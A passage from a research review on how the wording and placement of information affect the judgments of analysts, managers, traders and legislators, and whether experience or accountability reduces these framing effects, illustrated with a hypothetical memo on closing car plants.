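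The analysts rated the quality of the company's reporting similarly in all three versions, so most probably did not notice the tactic. But the groups were too small to show that the analysts ignored the source of the growth altogether. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with the analysts valuing the company up to about $3 lower when the growth came from trading gains than when it came from sales.

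Lack of time may have been part of the problem. The analysts followed 52 companies on average and spent 40% of their time analysing shares. In a 2,000-hour year, that leaves about 15 hours per company.

### The same item in two different statements

The second experiment tested whether clearer reporting would help. Comprehensive income adds gains and losses that have not yet reached net income, and removes those the company had already counted in earlier years. It was $8.9 million whether the company had kept its holdings or traded them. Hirst and Hopkins gave accounts to another 62 analysts. These accounts showed how net income and comprehensive income were related, either in a separate performance statement directly after the income statement or in the statement of changes in equity, which analysts tend to regard as one of the least useful parts of the accounts. The table compares these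 analysts' valuations with those from the first experiment.

| Position of comprehensive income | Company that sold and rebought | Company that kept its holdings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown, but possible to work out | $15.78 | $11.25 | $4.53 |
| Statement of changes in equity | $14.81 | $12.49 | $2.32 |
| Separate performance statement | $13.40 | $12.57 | $0.83 |

Hirst and Hopkins conclude that the performance statement helped analysts see through the tactic and the equity statement did not, because only the $0.83 gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the last two gaps differ by only $1.49, with a rough margin of error of $3.50 either way. The experiment gives good evidence that a prominent explanation is better than leaving analysts to work out the figure, but much weaker evidence that the performance statement is better than the equity statement, which is the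 only comparison in which only the position changes.

The study nevertheless helped inform a change in accounting rules, according to UT Austin News' *Hirst Wins Research Award for Paper that Informed 2011 Accounting Standards Rule* (2011). That year, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, stopped companies from reporting comprehensive income in the equity statement.

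Until then, many companies had preferred that position. Jordan and Clark, in *Comprehensive Income*, found that 63% of a sample of financial firms used the equity statement, and that the choice was related to the size and direction of the items. An analyst could therefore reasonably have drawn conclusions from the items' position, but it should have added little information once the analyst had read the items themselves.

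The final valuations do not show whether analysts overlooked the equity statement or read it and gave it little weight. Maines and McDaniel (2000), in *Effects of comprehensive-income characteristics on nonprofessional investors' judgments*, tested these steps separately. Participants standing in for ordinary investors read about a company whose comprehensive income was either volatile or stable. The position of the figures had no significant effect on whether participants found them or on how volatile they thought the figures were. But position did affect how much weight they gave the volatility, which influenced their judgments of the company and its managers only when the figures appeared in a statement of comprehensive income.

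The later working paper *Fair Values, Comprehensive Income Reporting, and Bank Analysts' Risk and Valuation Judgments* reports an experiment with 80 buy-side analysts who specialised in banks and other financial institutions. When the accounts recorded only some assets and debts at current market value, the analysts' judgments of risk and value did not depend on which statement contained comprehensive income. The analysts may have found the figures in either place, or given them little weight in both.

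Hirst, Hopkins and Wahlen (2004), in *Fair values, income measurement, and bank analysts' risk and valuation judgments*, varied whether a bank's income included all changes in market value or only some, while keeping the underlying information the same. This changed the judgments of specialist bank analysts. Specialists may therefore be able to find an item wherever it appears and still rely too much on a total that leaves it out.

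### Debt, equity or something in between

Accountants also have to decide which category an item belongs in. A hybrid financial instrument has features of both debt and equity. Preferred shares, for instance, typically pay a fixed dividend, much as a loan pays interest, but can also carry voting rights. Suppose a company has financed €100 million of assets with €50 million of loans, €30 million of ordinary shares and €20 million of preferred shares. The company owes the same payments however the accountant classifies the preferred shares, but its debts equal 50% of its assets if they are classified as equity and 70% if they are classified as debt.

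Hopkins (1996), in *The effect of financial statement classification of hybrid financial instruments*, examined how this classification affects the share prices that financial analysts estimate. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that classification matters.

*How Do Experienced Users Evaluate Hybrid Financial Instruments?*, an experimental study from 2016, found that experienced finance professionals making credit-related judgments relied largely on an instrument's features, even though the accounts had already classified it as debt or equity. A second experiment extended this result to several other features, although the professionals disagreed about which ones mattered most. The finding differs from Hopkins's but does not directly contradict it, because his analysts estimated share prices. Someone assessing a loan has more reason to study what the borrower must pay and when.

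Market data suggest that investors use both a financial instrument's classification and the details in the notes. Bishop, Bradbury and van Zijl (2005), in *The Value Relevance of Information about Convertible Financial Instruments*, studied New Zealand companies from 1988 to 2002, when companies had considerable freedom in classifying convertibles (instruments that can turn into shares). Across 160 company-years, the classification helped explain a company's market value even after the researchers accounted for its net income and book value. Details in the notes helped explain market value only for some types of convertible.

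The companies' labels often differed from what the contracts implied. Bishop and colleagues treat convertibles as most like debt when the holder can choose between repayment and conversion. Holders had that choice in 71 cases, but companies classified convertibles as debt in only 36. Investors may have fixated on the labels. They may also have inferred from a debt label that the company expected to repay, since a company with that expectation has a reason to call the instrument debt.

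Sometimes neither "debt" nor "equity" is an adequate label on its own. *Investors' Assessment of the Dilution and Solvency Effects of Preferred Stock Instruments*, a paper from January 2026, points out that preferred shares resemble debt for ordinary shareholders because preferred holders have a prior claim on the company's assets, but resemble equity because a missed payment cannot bankrupt the company. A committee that reads only "equity" in a financing proposal would learn about the bankruptcy risk but not about the claim ahead of ordinary shareholders.

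### Measures that only one unit reports

Readers can also neglect a figure that is in plain view. A balanced scorecard combines financial results with measures of customer relations, internal processes, and learning and growth. Its advocates recommend that each business unit choose measures to suit its own strategy, so two units' scorecards usually share some measures and differ in others.

In *The Balanced Scorecard*, Lipe and Salterio asked MBA students to evaluate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Only the measures common to both divisions affected the evaluations, although the students also had measures unique to each division. Common measures are easier to compare, but a unique measure may better show whether a division is carrying out its strategy.

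Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in a study also called *The Balanced Scorecard*, confirmed the result. Evaluators relied more on the common measures than on the strategically linked ones, but this reversed when they received detailed information about how the measures related to each unit's strategy. Kaplan and Wisner, in *The judgmental effects of management communications and a fifth balanced scorecard category*, similarly found that evaluators gave less weight to measures of an unusual strategic goal when management had said little about it and the measures were in a separate category.

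But Gagne, Hollister and Tully found in *Using the Balanced Scorecard* (2006) that participants used both common and unique measures. Studies therefore do not reliably find that people ignore unique measures completely, though people may still give them too little weight.

The same thing could happen when a memo uses a table to compare Plan A and Plan B for the car plants. Cost and jobs saved apply to both plans, but Plan B might be the only one that would keep a team of battery engineers whom a rival wants to hire. The committee may overlook that advantage because it has no counterpart in Plan A's column, unless the drafter explains why the company's strategy depends on those engineers.

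### Price charts and return charts

A drafter can present the same share price history as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns. A share that costs €100, €104, €102 and €107 at the end of four successive months has returns of 4.0%, −1.9% and 4.9%. The line appears to climb, while the bars draw attention to the fall in the third month.

Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, compared price lines with return bars using participants from a German university's laboratory pool, whose average age was 23. In the first study, 179 people forecast the next month's performance from a year of simulated data. Return bars lowered forecasts by 1.7 percentage points. In a second study of 169 people, who earned more for accurate forecasts, the difference was 1.0 percentage point and fell just short of conventional statistical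 significance.

The format also changed which data people used. Those who saw price lines extrapolated only from the most recent months, while those who saw return bars and had to forecast a return used the whole year. The format had less effect on people who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers.

Glaser and colleagues conclude that experience is not a useful remedy, but they did not test the charts on professionals. In their third study, they asked 212 finance professionals, with an average of 23 years in the industry, to forecast Germany's DAX share index as either a level or a return. Those who forecast a return were more optimistic by 1.1 percentage points a month, or 110 points when the index is at 10,000. This shows that experienced forecasters react to the format of a question, but the effect may not extend to charts.

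Earlier experiments on chart format had mixed results. Glaser and colleagues cite one that found no effect and another in which bars showing returns made people more optimistic. They suggest that other differences between the charts, such as showing prices more frequently than returns, may have affected these results.

Professionals do react to the shape of a price chart. In *Determinants of investor expectations and satisfaction*, Schwaiger, Kirchler and colleagues (2018) showed price paths to 150 finance professionals and 576 students, and varied the order of rises and falls and the final return. The professionals were most optimistic and most satisfied when the price fell first and then recovered. However, a different path gives the reader different information, which a change from lines to bars does not, and some investors may have reasons to expect a recent rise to continue.

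### What experience seems to improve

Most of the accounting experiments tested either professionals or novices, not both, so any conclusion about experience depends on comparing different tasks. Experience most clearly helps people decide how much weight to give information. Experienced users of hybrid instruments judged them by their features rather than their label, while the ordinary investors in Maines and McDaniel's study found the relevant figures but used them only when they were displayed prominently.

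Whether experience helps people find information is less clear. The bank analysts may have known where to look, but Hirst and Hopkins' analysts apparently missed trading gains they could have worked out from the accounts. Experience also does not reliably protect the final valuation, since even bank specialists reacted to how a bank calculated its income.

### Summary, body and appendix

The drafter of a strategy memo has similar choices. Suppose Plan B's one-third chance of saving all three plants depends on a pay agreement, and the union has rejected two similar agreements before. The drafter could state this in the executive summary, the body or an appendix, and the memo would contain the same facts in each case.

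A committee with an hour for a 60-page file has a minute per page, so some members will not reach the appendix. Others may read about the union there but assume the drafter would have put a serious obstacle in the summary. Even a member who knows about the rejected agreements may give them less weight than the "one-third chance" on the first page.

Putting the warning in the summary should help, but it may not be enough for a reader who is fixated on the headline figure. If the one-third estimate leaves out the union's earlier refusals, the drafter should also recalculate it. Suppose the analysts put the chance at one in five once they include the refusals. Reporting "a one-in-five chance" would then save the committee from having to adjust "a one-third chance, subject to union agreement" itself.

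Directors may react differently from analysts, who have more training in accounts and usually work alone. A director can question the drafter or rely on a colleague who has read the appendix. But directors also see many unfamiliar proposals and, unlike a bank specialist, may not know which page is likely to contain the problem.

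## Whether experience protects decision-makers

Whether experience protects an approver from the wording of a memo depends on the kind of experience she has, because each kind gives people the chance to learn something different. A trader makes hundreds of deals a week, a battery engineer knows one technology thoroughly, a department head has managed staff for 20 years, and a cabinet minister settles questions that nobody more junior could settle.

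### What each kind of experience can teach

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer regular cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players and firefighters usually meet both conditions, while long-term political forecasters do not.

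Large approvals rarely offer repeated practice or prompt, clear feedback. A chief executive may close plants three times in a career, each time in a different market. The results take years to arrive, and nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have done. Even perfect feedback would come too slowly, because by a standard calculation an executive would need to see the results of about 70 gambles like Plan B to tell reliably whether they succeed one time in three or one time in five.

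Repeated trading comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because a dealer who holds on to bad stock soon loses money. But what the dealer learns may apply only to the goods they trade.

Technical expertise could help even without feedback. An expert has her own standard for a good result and knows things about the options that the memo leaves out, so she depends less on its wording. But knowing a subject is different from having practice making choices about it. The experienced physicians who chose between surgery and radiation were influenced by the wording as much as patients were.

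Managers make many decisions over the years, but most are small, and few can later be clearly judged right or wrong. A project may succeed only because demand happened to rise, and the manager who approved it may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

People in high office have usually come through a long selection process and have capable staff. But they also work further from the facts and depend more on documents that others have written. The decisions that reach them are rarer and take longer to show results.

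### Card dealers and environmental economists

Some of the best evidence that practice can remove a bias comes from the economist John List's work on the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. In an experiment published in 2003, he gave people at a sports memorabilia show one of two collectables of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have received the item they liked less and swapped it. Ordinary visitors swapped far less often than that, but dealers and frequent traders swapped close to half the time.

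In a later experiment, List induced randomly chosen people to trade more, and the endowment effect weakened among them too. This suggests that dealers show a weaker effect at least partly because of their trading experience, not just because they are people who never grow attached to things.

A treasurer who buys and sells bonds all day might gain protection similar to that of card dealers. Dealers hold cards to sell them, so parting with one hardly feels like a loss. But the head of a division doesn't hold a factory for sale, and may never have sold one before.

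Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested whether people who know a subject well still follow a default. In 2008, environmental economists registering online for a conference in Gothenburg could offset the carbon emissions of their flights for €10 from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. They were randomly assigned a form that preselected payment, preselected non-payment or required a choice. Among the 240 economists in the analysis, the share who paid was 43.2% when payment was the default, 39.3% when non-payment was the default and 46.8% when they had to choose.

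The gap between the two defaults was about 4 percentage points, far below the average of 27 points for yes-or-no defaults in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be from 11 points in the opposite direction to 19 points in the expected one. An average-sized effect is therefore unlikely among these economists, but one of 10 or 15 points is still possible.

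Löfgren and colleagues conclude that default effects weaken with experience. They had no inexperienced group using the same form, so the conclusion is based on a comparison with studies of other choices. Many of the economists had probably also made up their minds about carbon offsets long before they registered, whereas an approver can know an industry well and still have no opinion on a new proposal.

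### Traders who see their results too often

Professional traders get frequent feedback, as List's dealers did, yet they can be highly sensitive to how their results are grouped. This effect, called myopic loss aversion, combines loss aversion with a habit of judging results over short periods or one at a time.

Suppose a company can take on three independent projects. Each has a one-third chance of earning €2.5 million and a two-thirds chance of losing €1 million. If the drafter presents them in separate memos, the approver sees a 67% chance of a loss each time. If the drafter presents them as a package, the approver sees a 30% chance of an overall loss and an average gain of €0.5 million.

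This calculation again uses *λ* for the weight on losses and, for simplicity, omits the curvature of the value formula. One project is worth (2.5 − 2*λ) / 3 million euros to the approver, which is positive if *λ* is below 1.25. The package is worth (37.5 − 24*λ*) / 27 million euros, which is positive if *λ* is below about 1.56. An approver with a *λ* of 1.4 would therefore reject every project separately but accept all three together. At Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25, she would reject the projects either way, although the package would look less bad than three separate projects.

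Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, used the same odds in an experiment with 64 undergraduates and 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. Most of the trading-floor group were probably less sensitive to small sums than the students, so each unit was worth four cents to them and one cent to the students. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units. Some chose a bet and saw the result every round. Others chose one bet for three rounds at a time and then saw the combined result.

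| Group | Average bet, round by round | Average bet, three rounds at a time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Students | 51 | 63 | 12 |

Haigh and List expected the traders to show less myopic loss aversion than the students, but the traders showed more. The gap between what people bet when they decided for three rounds at a time and what they bet when they decided round by round was wider for traders. About two-thirds of the difference between the two groups' gaps arose because traders bet more than students when deciding for three rounds at a time. When deciding round by round, traders bet slightly less than students, but chance could explain that difference. The result therefore need not mean that the traders minded losses more.

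Later researchers questioned whether the effect exists outside such artificial gambles. In 2017, John Beshears and colleagues found no sign of it when they used more realistic investment returns. In *Do MTurkers Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2021), Schwaiger and Hueber tested 937 online workers and found the original result only among the more attentive ones.

*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. The effect appeared in all six versions of the experiment, with a *d* between 0.27 and 0.45. In the most realistic version, investments rose by 25% or fell by 10% each period, and gains and losses accumulated over 30 periods. Students who decided for three periods at a time invested 12 percentage points more of their money than those who decided every period.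 Myopic loss aversion therefore seems real among students, but a test on students alone cannot confirm that professionals show more of it.

In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) tested professional currency traders who had signed up to try a new trading platform and did not know they were in an experiment. Some saw prices every second and others every four hours, but all could trade at any time during market hours. Those who saw prices less often invested 33% more in the risky fund and earned 53% more profit.

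The profit figure is weak evidence about traders' usual markets, because the researchers designed the fund to rise on average, and it rose unusually sharply in one week. The 33% figure is also open to some doubt, because 35% of the 342 people who registered never logged in, and the analysis left out anyone who made no trades. If how often people saw prices affected who chose to trade, the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

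Researchers also disagree about the cause. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, separately varied how often people saw results and how often they could change their investment. The effect came mainly from how often they could change it. That is hard to reconcile with the result for the currency traders, who differed only in how often they saw prices.

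If frequent results cause the caution, a board that wants to support a risky project through a bad quarter could ask for fewer reports. If frequent decisions cause it, the board would have to give up some chances to cancel the project. When the project is failing, losing those chances does much more harm than getting fewer reports.

### Golfers and the limits of feedback

In an analysis of more than 2.5 million putts published in 2011, Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer found that professional golfers holed about two percentage points more of their putts for par, the standard number of strokes for a hole, than of comparable putts for birdie, which is one stroke better. A player's score is the total number of strokes, so both putts count equally. The difference appeared even though professionals putt thousands of times, see each result within seconds and compete for large prizes, all of which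 should help them unlearn a bias.

Professional golfers make putts for par slightly more often than comparable putts for birdie, although a stroke counts the same in either case. Pope and Schweitzer argue that golfers treat a score worse than par as a loss and try harder to avoid it. The effect is small, but it persisted among people who get nearly ideal feedback.

Experience may not protect decision-makers from framing effects because they see the outcome of a choice but not how the framing influenced it. A golfer who misses a putt sees that the ball stayed out, but not that he would have concentrated harder if the same putt had been for par. A manager who gambles to reach a budget target and fails can see the size of the shortfall, but may never learn that the target made the gamble attractive.

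### Legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel

Research on people in high office is rare. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The legislators in the framing experiment had first been elected an average of eight or nine years earlier. The samples and estimates in the table come from the study's appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

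In the framing experiment, 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens answered the disease problem in either the gain or the loss wording. In another experiment, 377 legislators and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers randomly presented one plan as the status quo.

| Choice | Legislators | Citizens |
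|---|---|---|
| Gamble, gain wording | 41% | 36% |
| Gamble, loss wording | 80% | 71% |
| 3% plan, when it was the status quo | 69% | 68% |
| 3% plan, when the 5% plan was the status quo | 34% | 40% |

The loss wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among legislators and 35 among citizens. By the conversion used for the accountants, these effects equal a *d* of about 0.95 for legislators and 0.80 for citizens. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, but the wording clearly affected the legislators. Even the low end of the margin of error for legislators, a *d* of about 0.54, is close to the usual effect for this problem.

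Presenting the 3% plan as the status quo raised its support by 35 percentage points among legislators and 28 among citizens (*d* of about 0.8 and 0.6). Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do, but the evidence for this difference is thin. Averaged over both plans, 67% of legislators and 64% of citizens chose the existing one, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the difference came from Canada, where the figures were 76% and 60%; in Belgium they were 64% and 65%. A safer conclusion is that both groups were strongly, and about equally, attached to the status quo.

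A further experiment resembled an approval memo more closely. In its scenario, a government department had lent $500 million to small businesses and recovered only $300 million or $450 million, depending on the version. The department now asked for another $100 million and projected that the programme would recover both this sum and the rest of the original investment. Of the 382 legislators, 84% voted for the extension, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens.

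Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to escalate commitment, or to put more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it. But anyone who believed the department's projection had a good reason to approve. Support was also slightly lower when the earlier loss was larger, the opposite of what escalation would produce, although this could be due to chance. The legislators may have trusted the officials more than citizens did. If so, the result is more relevant to how much approvers rely on a drafter's forecast than to how they respond to past losses.

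The legislators answered in interviews and the citizens online, and the choices were hypothetical. The legislators were older on average and more often men, but the results mostly stayed the same when the researchers compared them with citizens of similar age and sex. Company directors know their own business better than a legislator knows an invented economic plan, so wording might influence them less when they decide on a familiar matter. When deciding on an unfamiliar acquisition, they would be in much the same position as the legislators.

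### Seniority among managers

Few studies compare managers who differ only in seniority. Boudreau compared personnel executives with undergraduates rather than junior managers, so his layoff study can't separate the effect of years in management from the effects of age or practical knowledge of layoffs. The wording affected one group more strongly than the other, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

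Of Boudreau's 76 executives, 52 answered on a computer during a training course and knew that the class would discuss the results. The other 24 worked for one company and answered on paper. The wording had no clear effect in either setting. Across executives and students, people who answered on a screen chose the gamble more often than those who answered on paper, but they reacted to the wording about as strongly. Boudreau did not assign people to screen or paper at random, so other differences between the groups may explain why screen users chose the gamble more often.

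*Can professionals “keep the tiller straight” in organizations?* (Angioletti, Acconito and colleagues, 2024) compared senior and junior professionals at organisations in northern Italy. The 29 seniors had held a managerial role for at least five years, and the 32 juniors had two or three years' experience. In one problem, participants chose which of four factories to keep open and rated their confidence in the choice. They then read that the other employees would lose their jobs as a result, and rated their confidence again. The researchers counted a small drop in confidence as resistance to reframing.

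Senior and junior participants did not differ significantly, but a study with groups of this size has only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The task also did not measure susceptibility to framing, because participants could not change their decision after the new description, and losing confidence when reminded of the people affected is hardly an error. The study is therefore not good evidence for or against the idea that seniority protects approvers from framing.

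Long-serving decision-makers can also appear to have learned from experience when they lasted because of traits they already had. Bodnaruk and Simonov, in *Loss Averse Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors*, asked 68 Swedish fund managers in 2004 whether they would accept an even chance of winning 30 kronor (about $3.75) or losing 20, and whether they would accept a package of six such bets. Twenty-five managers refused both offers, 17 accepted both, and 26 accepted only the package, much as myopic loss aversion predicts.

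By the end of 2012, 36% of the managers who had refused both offers had lost their contracts involuntarily, compared with 6% of those who had accepted both. The more loss-averse managers' funds also had risk-adjusted returns that were 1.2% to 2.1% lower per year. The groups were small, and loss aversion may not have caused the dismissals. But if loss-averse managers leave more often, those who remain after 20 years will be less loss-averse on average, even if none of them has changed.

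### Which effects survive among experienced people

The studies in the table tested people with relevant professional experience, though few were senior executives. The table leaves out Hodgkinson and colleagues' study of senior managers, who also reacted to gain and loss wording, because its task is harder to compare with the others.

| Lever | People tested | Did the effect survive? | Size | Quality of evidence |
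|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss wording | 154 legislators (Sheffer and colleagues) | Yes | 39 points, *d* ≈ 0.95 | Good, though hypothetical and outside business |
| Gain-loss wording | 72 senior financial managers (Sullivan) | Yes | 38 points, *d* ≈ 0.9 | Fair; small groups |
| Gain-loss wording | 747 advisers and mostly leaders in Norway (Mayiwar) | Yes, weakly | *d* of 0.15 to 0.18 | Fair; everyone saw both wordings |
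| Gain-loss wording | 76 personnel executives (Boudreau) | Not detected | 0 points, give or take 22 | Weak; small and unreviewed |
| Benchmark | 84 managers in Europe (Payne and colleagues) | Probably | Choice of the wider gamble rose from 35% to 66% | Fair; the outcomes moved, not the benchmark |
| Threat label | Upper-middle-level executives (Fredrickson) | Not detected | Unknown | Weak; concerned how to decide, not what to approve |
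| Default | 240 environmental economists (Löfgren and colleagues) | Not detected | 4 points, give or take 15 | Fair; real money but no inexperienced group |
| Status quo | 377 legislators (Sheffer and colleagues) | Yes | 35 points, *d* ≈ 0.8 | Good, though hypothetical |
| Last year's budget | Senior executives in a business game (Hall and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Weak; number of executives not reported |
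| Recommendation | Judges in Kentucky (Albright) | Yes | 15 points | Good for judges; untested on boards |
| Position of information | 109 financial analysts (Hirst and Hopkins) | Yes for hidden against prominent figures | Valuation gap fell from $4.53 to $0.83 | Fair; weak on position alone |
| Grouping of results | 54 people from a trading floor (Haigh and List) | Yes | Bets rose from 45 to 75 units | Fair; small, but later tests support the effect in students |

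## What happens when executives must justify their decisions

Most of the experiments so far asked people to choose in private, but a chief executive who closes two plants will have to explain the decision to the board, the staff and perhaps a journalist. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a decision "accountability". Its effect on an approver depends on what these people will ask and how much she knows about their opinions.

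### Process, outcome and the audience's opinion

Others can judge an approver by how her decision turned out (outcome accountability) or by how she reached it (process accountability), for example whether she read the analysis and considered other plans. These judgments can conflict. Plan B for the car plants will fail two times in three, so a board that looks only at the result will usually blame a committee for choosing it, even if it was the better choice.

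In experiments, holding people accountable for how they decide (process accountability) has generally worked better than holding them accountable for the result (outcome accountability). In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less new money into a failing product when they expected to be judged on their decision process than when they expected to be judged on the result. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability improved people's judgments, but outcome accountability did not.

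Courts can also hold directors accountable for how they make a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving its sale. They had met for about two hours and relied on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. The buyer had offered well above the market price, but the court objected to how little the directors knew when they voted.

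It also matters whether people know their audience's opinion. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked students about political issues and told some of them they would have to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they did not know. Students who knew the listener's politics shifted their own views towards the listener's, while those who did not considered more arguments on both sides. Tetlock and colleagues later found that people who had committed to a view before learning they would have to justify it mostly looked for ways to defend it.

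Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only a narrow kind of accountability reliably makes people think harder and more self-critically. Before forming an opinion, the decision-maker must learn that she will have to justify it to an audience whose views she doesn't know. She must also believe that the audience wants an accurate judgment, cares more about her reasoning than about a particular result, is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

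Few approvals meet all these conditions. An executive often knows which plan the chair prefers, and may have told the drafter weeks earlier that she liked the idea. Professionals also respond to what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

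### Giving reasons for a risky choice

Some experiments suggest that having to give a reason weakens the effect of gain and loss wording. In 1991, Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley found the usual effect among students who only made a choice, but no significant effect among those who also had to write down their reasons. Kazuhisa Takemura reported a similar result in 1993 with Japanese students, some of whom expected to justify their choice.

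Someone who writes "I chose Plan A because it saves 2,000 jobs" may notice that 4,000 jobs will also be lost. This could happen even if nobody reads the sentence, so the benefit may come from writing rather than accountability. But the approver could also copy "saves 2,000 jobs for certain" from the memo into the minutes without further thought. More thought does not always help, either. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that people who enjoy effortful thinking were as susceptible to framing as others when they saw only one wording, and were more consistent than others only when they saw both.

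Accountability may help most when people can guess what a critic would say. In 1992, Simonson and Peter Nye found that accountability made people less likely to persist with something merely because they had already paid for it. Most people have heard the warning about throwing good money after bad, but there is no equally familiar warning about accepting a description of a closure in terms of "jobs saved".

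Accountability can strengthen a bias when the biased choice is the easiest to defend. Simonson showed this in 1989 with the attraction effect, in which a product becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is also on the list. The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice. A drafter who wants Plan A approved could therefore add a Plan C that closes the same plants but saves only 1,800 jobs. Nobody would choose Plan C, but the committee could say that Plan A was better than one of the alternatives.

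Having to answer for a choice can make politicians take more risks. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a version of the disease problem to 440 serving local politicians in the United States. The wording changed their willingness to gamble. Reminding them that the decision was public and could affect their election prospects made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to run again. Directors who hope for reappointment might react similarly, though voters and shareholders may reward different things.

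### Accountability and the status quo

Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1994 that people who were accountable for their decisions favored the status quo more strongly when a change would harm someone. Participants acted as drug regulators and judged a drug that would help some patients and harm others. They were more willing to accept its risks if it was already on the market than if it needed their approval, and this difference was larger among accountable participants. When the drug was new, accountable participants were also more inclined to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else.

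Closing a car plant creates victims whom everyone can identify, so an accountable committee may want to keep all three plants open for now or ask for another report. Postponing the decision would usually keep the plants open, but under the Friday clause it closes two of them. A drafter who expects the committee to hesitate could use such a clause to turn that hesitation into approval. This is a conjecture, since Tetlock and Boettger did not test a default that took effect while participants hesitated.

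Serving legislators showed no such general shift. *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias* (Sheffer, 2019) analysed how accountability affected 377 legislators' choice between two economic plans. The task implied more accountability for some participants than for others. The table shows the share who chose the status quo, with estimates from the study's appendix, *Supplementary Information for “Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias”*.

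| Group | Low accountability | High accountability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female legislators (132) | 60% | 72% | 12 points up |
| Male legislators (245) | 74% | 62% | 12 points down |
| All legislators (377) | 69% | 65% | 4 points down |
| Female citizens | 63% | 63% | None |
| Male citizens | 65% | 65% | None |

By a rough calculation, if accountability affected women and men alike, a gap this wide between their reactions would arise by chance about one time in 60. The evidence for each group separately is weaker. The fall among men was statistically significant, but the rise among women was not.

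The results for women also varied by country, but the groups were very small. All ten Canadian women in the high-accountability group chose the status quo, while among the 13 Israeli women the estimated share choosing it fell from 59% to 48%. Among men, the estimated share fell in all three countries.

Sheffer's main result held after allowing for electoral safety, measured from each legislator's last election result. This suggests that the result did not arise because women felt less secure in their seats and so had more to lose from a controversial change. Women were, if anything, slightly safer than men, scoring 0.46 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

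The overall change of four points could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Tetlock and Boettger, because neither economic plan had obvious victims. The samples were also small, and parliaments differ from boards, so the experiment doesn't justify using a director's sex to predict their vote.

### An experiment with 99 managers and doubtful data

One experiment appears to show directly how accountability and framing together affect managers' decisions. In *The Effect of Long-Term Bonus Frame and Perceived Justification Pressure*, Hartmann and Hunton describe 99 managers who decided whether to keep investing in a struggling project. Twenty formed a comparison group. The other 79 could receive a bonus of 30% of salary in each of four years if the project met its target. Some read that they would earn the bonus year by year, while others read that the company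 had already put the money in a trust account and would take back a year's share each time the project missed its target.

Hartmann and Hunton also varied who would receive reports of the project's problems. Under low justification pressure, only the manager and the chief operating officer received them. Under high pressure, managers in other parts of the company did too. On a scale from −5 to 5, support for the project averaged 3.97 with the loss wording and 1.97 with the gain wording when pressure was low. When pressure was high, the averages were 1.63 and 1.20. If these averages are taken at face value, loss wording encourages risk mainly when few people will hear about the project's problems.

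These figures should not count as evidence on the question. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), James Hunton's former employer, Bentley University, concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in two other papers. In its report, the university called all his research there suspect. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions, including a companion study on monitoring and the status quo. Hunton maintained through his lawyer that the data behind at least one retracted paper were valid, and the American Accounting Association found no evidence that his co-authors had known of any misconduct.

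The findings of fabrication do not prove that the 99-manager data are false. But the working paper oddly reports that every manager under low pressure said nobody else would see the reports, although they had just read that their superior would. This may be a typing error. The interaction between bonus wording and justification pressure remains a hypothesis until someone repeats the experiment with new data.

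### Following the frame to look sensible

An approver may follow a frame because she expects others to follow it. For *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected by Loss-Gain Framing*, Dorison and Heller (2022) ran three preregistered experiments in which nearly 2,000 American adults judged other people's choices. An earlier poster, *The reputational costs of ignoring decision frames* (2020), describes the designs.

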